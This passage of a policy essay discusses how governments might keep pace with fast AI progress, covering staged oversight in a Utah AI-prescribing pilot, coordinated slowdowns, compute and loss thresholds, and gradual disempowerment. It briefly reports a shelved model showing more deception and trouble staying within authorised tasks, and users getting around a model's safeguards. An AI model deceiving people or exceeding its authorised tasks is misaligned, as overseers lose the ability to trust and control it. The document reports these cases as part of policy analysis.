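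Like Sarma and colleagues, Forethought suggests using the automation of half of AI research as a trigger for a response, because each advance may otherwise look too small to justify one. If the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude does with only high-level supervision kept rising as it did between March and August 2026, it would pass 50 per cent in January 2027. That measure is not identical to the proposed trigger and covers only one company, but a government that wants to use the trigger may have little time to decide what should follow.

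Legislators can also let a regulator change the details of a law. The AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Parliament and the member states then normally have three months to object. This is much quicker than passing a new act, though it gives elected politicians less control. In the United States such powers have to be explicit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

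An expiry date reduces the cost of an early mistake. In the invented example, a bad law costs $1 billion. If that damage builds up evenly over ten years, a law that expires after two would cause only $200 million of it. The expected cost of a mistake then falls from $300 million to $60 million, and the break-even value of p falls from 5 to 2.6 per cent. However, legislators might also let a good law lapse just before it was needed. A one-in-ten chance of this would reduce the expected harm avoided to $9 billion and raise the break-even point to 2.9 per cent, still below the original 5 per cent.

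AI itself could help governments respond faster. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis argued that faster technology requires faster government, and that AI could act as a "fire alarm" by finding links between new technologies and their effects. In 2025, Forethought said that British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. It recommended changing procurement rules, agreeing confidentiality terms with AI companies and training staff before a crisis.

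These tools would speed up only part of the work. If drafting takes a tenth of a three-year legislative process, an AI that drafts instantly saves less than four months. It might save more by summarising thousands of consultation responses or looking for loopholes, but politicians still have to agree. Better drafting would have done little to change Russia's position in the UN talks.

Lawmaking can also become too fast. Kolt warns that AI could produce new rules so quickly that people wouldn't know what the law was. If the agent that drafts a law and the agent that interprets it run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes. A government could let AI monitor events and draft rules at machine speed, but still give people several weeks' notice before most rules take effect.

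### A pilot in Utah

Utah is testing a way to relax human oversight as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that the company calls this a first in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, so new prescriptions were a further step.

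The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

Because the stages depend on the number of patients, Utah didn't have to predict how quickly people would use the service. If few sign up, close oversight lasts longer. The state also limited the possible harm by starting with a mild condition and a short list of drugs. Starting with powerful heart medicines would have been much riskier, even with the same stages.

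The numbers also limit what the pilot can reveal. Suppose a serious mistake affects one patient in n, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake among k patients is

1 − (1 − 1/n)<sup>k</sup>

| Frequency of the mistake | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

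The doctors are therefore very likely to find a common mistake in the first 500 patients but will probably miss a rare one, even if they recognise every error they see. Weekly samples can catch some of the mistakes they miss. If a doctor checks 20 prescriptions and 5 per cent of all prescriptions are wrong, the doctor has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error that week. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 2 per cent, and complaints and reports of side effects would be more useful than the samples.

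A service that grows very fast could also reach the required number of patients too early. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so if 500 patients signed up in the first fortnight, the last stage would begin before anyone knew whether the treatments had helped. A rule for similar pilots could require both 500 patients and at least three months. It could also restart the count whenever the company makes a major change to the model, since the earlier results might not apply to the new version.

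This approach suits services where each mistake harms one patient and doctors can see the results. It would be much less suitable for an AI system that could cause a disaster on its first use. The EU also plans to offer supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes. The European Commission says every member state should have at least one running by August 2027. The postponement delayed the sandboxes as well.

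### What society cannot leave until later

Governments can't prepare for everything, and some problems may be easier to solve with better AI. Forethought gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, where extra effort now may achieve little if AI will soon do this far better. It recommends preparing early for problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, and for those where the chance to act will pass before then. Work that takes years also has to begin early, even if the problem is still some way off.

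This test assumes that later AI will be trustworthy and that the right people will be able to use it. If either is doubtful, fewer problems can wait.

Preparation for income support has to start early because payment systems take years to build. In March 2020 Congress passed a large pandemic aid package within weeks. It gave unemployed workers a flat extra $600 a week, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't quickly calculate a percentage of each person's former wage, so many people received more than they had earned at work. A government could build a system now that can pay different amounts to different people, and decide later how much to pay and when.

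Retraining is harder to prepare because nobody knows which jobs will last. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. If AI changes jobs faster than trade did, the gain might disappear sooner. Short courses that people can repeat may then be safer than a two-year course for one occupation. Income support depends less on a correct forecast because it helps workers whichever jobs disappear.

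Schools face an even longer delay. A child who started school at five in 2026 will turn eighteen in 2039, and teachers can't know what AI will be able to do by then. Skladany suggests a law that would restrict children's access to AI if it harmed them and fund more of it in schools if it helped them learn. To use such a law, a government would need to know how well children read, concentrate and solve problems before AI becomes more common, which it can measure now but not in 2030.

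Public debate takes time too. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a group of 99 members of the public and a chairperson, began discussing abortion in November 2016, and a referendum changed the constitution in May 2018. Eighteen months is quick for such a divisive question, but it might be too slow in a rapid takeoff. A government may therefore want citizens to discuss matters such as the rights of AI systems before it has to decide.

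Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Forethought imagines the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if it builds superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has much less reason to make the promise. The deal would be hard to enforce afterwards, but negotiators can at least look for ways to enforce it while both sides still want it.

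Elections and appointments create another delay. An American senator who won a full term in November 2026 will normally serve until January 2033. If AI develops quickly, many of the people who make the most important decisions may already be in office, so it is worth helping them understand AI now.

Resilience is the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Hospitals can keep offline copies of patient records and practise working without their computers. Governments can pay more people to maintain open-source software, so that volunteers don't have to fix thousands of AI-discovered flaws alone. These measures would also help during an ordinary cyberattack or power cut, even if AI developed slowly.

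## Whether AI development can be kept gradual by choice

Institutions that can't respond faster could still keep up if AI developed more slowly. Computer hardware doesn't force companies to train the next model as soon as they can. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that AI able to build its own successor is "not inevitable", and that the future depends partly on what people choose to do if current trends continue.

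Suppose a dangerous ability will appear after three more doublings of AI's time horizon, and a government needs eighteen months to prepare for it. If time horizons double every four months, the government has only a year. If developers slow down so that each doubling takes eight months, it has two years. A one-off delay helps much less, because the government gains only six weeks if every developer stops for six weeks and then goes back to the old pace.

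Most of the delays so far have been short. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Earlier that month, according to AP, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. In a year at double speed, even a complete six-week halt would cancel less than a quarter of the extra progress. But in September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

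### Why companies race when they would rather not

Imagine two companies competing for a market worth 100 units. If they develop AI at the same pace, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of one is 10 per cent if both go slowly, 30 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. On average, they can expect:

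| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 14, B gets 56 |
| **A races** | A gets 56, B gets 14 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (56 instead of 45) or races (30 instead of 14). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 30 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had slowed down.

An agreement with penalties could change this. A company gains 11 units by cheating on a joint slowdown, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of more than 22 units removes the incentive to cheat.

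Penalties may be unnecessary if the companies are frightened enough. If the chance of disaster with a single racer were 50 per cent, racing against a slow rival would bring in only 40, and each company would prefer to stay slow. But it would need to know that its rival was also staying slow, because slowing down alone would still leave it worse off.

Companies do attach this kind of condition to their support for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in June 2026 Anthropic backed a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms. Four months earlier, it had dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors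 went ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies would then enforce. But he also saw building defences against dangerous AI as a strong reason to keep training much smarter models quickly.

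### Ways to slow down

| Method | What it restricts | Who can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Who may use a finished model | Customers and the public, in part | Development continues, and rivals may release similar models to everyone |
| Holding a model back | The release of one model | Mainly the company | The company uses the model internally or moves on to another |
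| Verified joint pause | Training and research by everyone in the agreement | Inspectors from several countries | Someone hides a project, or the agreement collapses |
| Limits on computing power | The size of a training run, or the total supply of chips | Authorities that can track chips and inspect data centres | Better algorithms get the same result with less computing |
| Legal ban | Building certain kinds of AI | Regulators and courts | The definition is wrong, or developers work abroad |

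Anthropic chose a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview, but governments can also restrict access. On a Friday evening in June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and a week later they were still unavailable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, says officials objected that users could get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to fix insecure code. He argues that Anthropic couldn't remove this weakness without making the model bad at programming. A government that already has the legal power can therefore act within hours, but it can do so even when it has misjudged the problem. The order covered only the use of two finished models, so Anthropic was still free to train the next one.

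In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The public therefore waited perhaps a month longer for a new model, which may have been safer, but outsiders had little way to check how much the company's internal work had slowed.

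An earlier restriction at OpenAI is a clearer example. In August, the company moved GPT-6 Astra onto more secure computers after early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the next week the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI was trying to secure one kind of model, so this wasn't necessarily a failure. But a rule meant to slow a whole company would have to cover everything the company could do with the same chips.

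Amodei has proposed a restriction aimed more directly at self-improvement, under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If a new generation takes a year, a 90-day wait adds about 25 per cent. If AI cuts the work to a month, the same wait makes each generation take four months. In Yudkowsky's 1996 doubling series, a three-month wait after each doubling would stop the speed from ever becoming infinite.

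The wait between generations limits how many can come out in a year, but each could still bring a bigger jump than the last. Companies might also describe a new model as an update to an old one. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, which would help catch this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they haven't fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

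### A joint slowdown that others can check

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the company should pause the relevant work and tell its competitors, who should pause theirs too. This requires less trust than a promise to stop for good, but competition law may be an obstacle. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

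The most detailed plan for an international slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Unlike the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the deal in an August interview with Lawfare. All new AI chips would go to two kinds of data centre. Some would be used to answer users' questions in private, but the connections between their chips would be so slow that training a model there would be very inefficient. The rest would be used for research and training, with inspectors from several countries present and all the work published. Other countries and independent scientists could then see how developers were training each model.

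AI development is easier to check than most kinds of research because it needs so much specialised equipment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that only a few companies design or manufacture the chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to inspectors.

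The remaining 1 per cent might still matter. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research would be about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power, and about ten times slower with a hundredth. A hidden project with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would then work at about a tenth of the speed of a project that had them all. But it could copy the best ideas from published research, so the openness that makes cheating easier to detect would also help any project that cheated without being caught.

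A long slowdown can also make a later transition faster. If the number of chips grew a hundredfold during the deal and the deal then collapsed, research that would once have taken a year might take about five weeks. To guard against this, the plan would place new data centres where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo regards this placement as a fail-safe and thinks the deal could work without it, though at greater risk.

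Critics doubt the plan's politics more than its engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that knowing what the other side is doing doesn't give anyone the authority to stop it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in great detail how to make computing visible but has no real procedure for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, little of importance happens before the deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks serious American regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely.

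Even if everything went to plan, the transition might not be slow enough for laws to keep up. In the plan's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 per cent a year, doubling every sixteen months. In the three years that a law can take to pass, the economy would grow to nearly five times its size.

### Why limits on computing miss some progress

A limit on the computing power used to train one model is the simplest rule to check. California's law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that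 were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

METR's work supports Kaplan's account. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason for Anthropic's recent acceleration, although it relied on the company's own data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had warned that rules based on the scale of training would weaken if progress came from other sources.

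A lower threshold would help for a while. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Better algorithms would offset this tenfold cut in about two years if efficiency kept tripling annually, or in one year if it grew tenfold annually.

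Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. A limit on the total number of chips could slow algorithmic progress, while a limit on the computing used in each training run would still let a company run thousands of smaller experiments. How much a limit on total chips would help depends on whether small experiments are enough to find the best algorithms, which researchers still dispute.

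*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on training, chip tracking and a ban on dangerous research. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard than to count chips.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki instead proposes a limit based partly on how well a model predicts the next token after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a huge collection of text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain prediction error, or loss, until they had reached a specific safety goal, such as a new way to monitor what models are thinking. Loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to get its groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative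 abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on computing does not.

It would not catch improvements from later stages of training, as Pachocki acknowledged. Kaplan's reply included these figures for OpenAI's models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
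|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears companies would use even more if only pretraining were limited. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI is speeding up research. The combination would be harder to get around than any single number, but also harder for rival companies and countries to agree on.

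### Bans and talks between governments

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of traits matters because a ban on superintelligence alone might apply only once someone had built it. But a list that is too broad could ban useful products, and an article in *Reason* argued that this one would make today's AI illegal. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

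Such a law would need unusually wide support. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. To override a veto, supporters need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so even if they all voted for a ban, they would need at least eleven Republican senators and perhaps forty Republican representatives.

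An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and neither government seemed keen to slow down when Amodei called for it in September. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

However, Axios reported that after a summit in September the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China's account said that AI should stay under human control. These talks don't yet restrict anyone's training, but the incident channel could give each country earlier warning of trouble, and a verified slowdown would have to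 begin with negotiations.

### Objections to slowing down

Slowing down may let less careful developers take the lead. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. A short slowdown is easier to defend. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, so American companies could give up a few months and still be ahead. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. A longer slowdown needs China's agreement. Within one country, a law works better than a voluntary promise because it also applies to companies that would never have made the promise.

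A slowdown also delays benefits such as new medicines. As a rough illustration, suppose AI would bring equally large benefits in each of the next hundred years, unless a catastrophe at the start prevented them. A one-year delay that lost the first year's benefits would reduce the total by 1 per cent, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Even then, some patients would die during that year of diseases that AI would have cured. The delay would not be worthwhile if it did nothing for safety, which is quite possible if developers simply wait. Companies could limit the loss by continuing to use today's models in medicine while they hold back the next ones.

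Pachocki's argument about defences has a similar answer, at least for software. Existing models have found too many serious flaws for volunteers to repair, so a smarter model isn't always what defenders lack most. They might badly need one if an attacker already had one.

The third worry is that a slowdown would concentrate power. Established companies might use safety rules to keep out competitors, as Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of trying to do, which Anthropic denies. Governments that controlled the chip supply would also have great influence over who could develop AI. One reader of Plan A thought that a government convinced of the danger would simply take over the companies.

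Kokotajlo replies that racing is worse, because the winner might control an army of obedient superintelligent systems. To reduce that risk, Plan A would spread power by publishing research so that companies in other countries could catch up. But more companies with advanced AI would then have to keep to the agreement, which may make the slowdown harder to maintain.

### Slow change that people fail to stop

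Slower development isn't always safe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future through many small steps, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI that seeks power.

They start from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a strong reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If it could get the same money by taxing a few AI companies, it would have less reason to care about the workers and more reason to listen to the companies. The companies could then use their influence to get laws passed that favour more automation.

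Competition makes each step hard to refuse, as it does for the two AI developers. A firm that keeps human managers may lose business to one with faster and cheaper AI managers. AI could therefore come to run the economy without anyone intending it, even if the owners of both firms would prefer that people run it.

The argument is theoretical, and the outcome isn't inevitable. People would still have votes, and they could own shares in AI companies or receive part of the profits. Norway gets a lot of money from oil but has remained a democracy with generous public services. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights and income while governments and employers still depend on them.

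Warning time could be long in this scenario, perhaps decades. But response time could grow as well, because the voters and workers who would have to demand a change would have less and less power to get it. There might also be no sudden event, like the flash crash, that persuades everyone to act.
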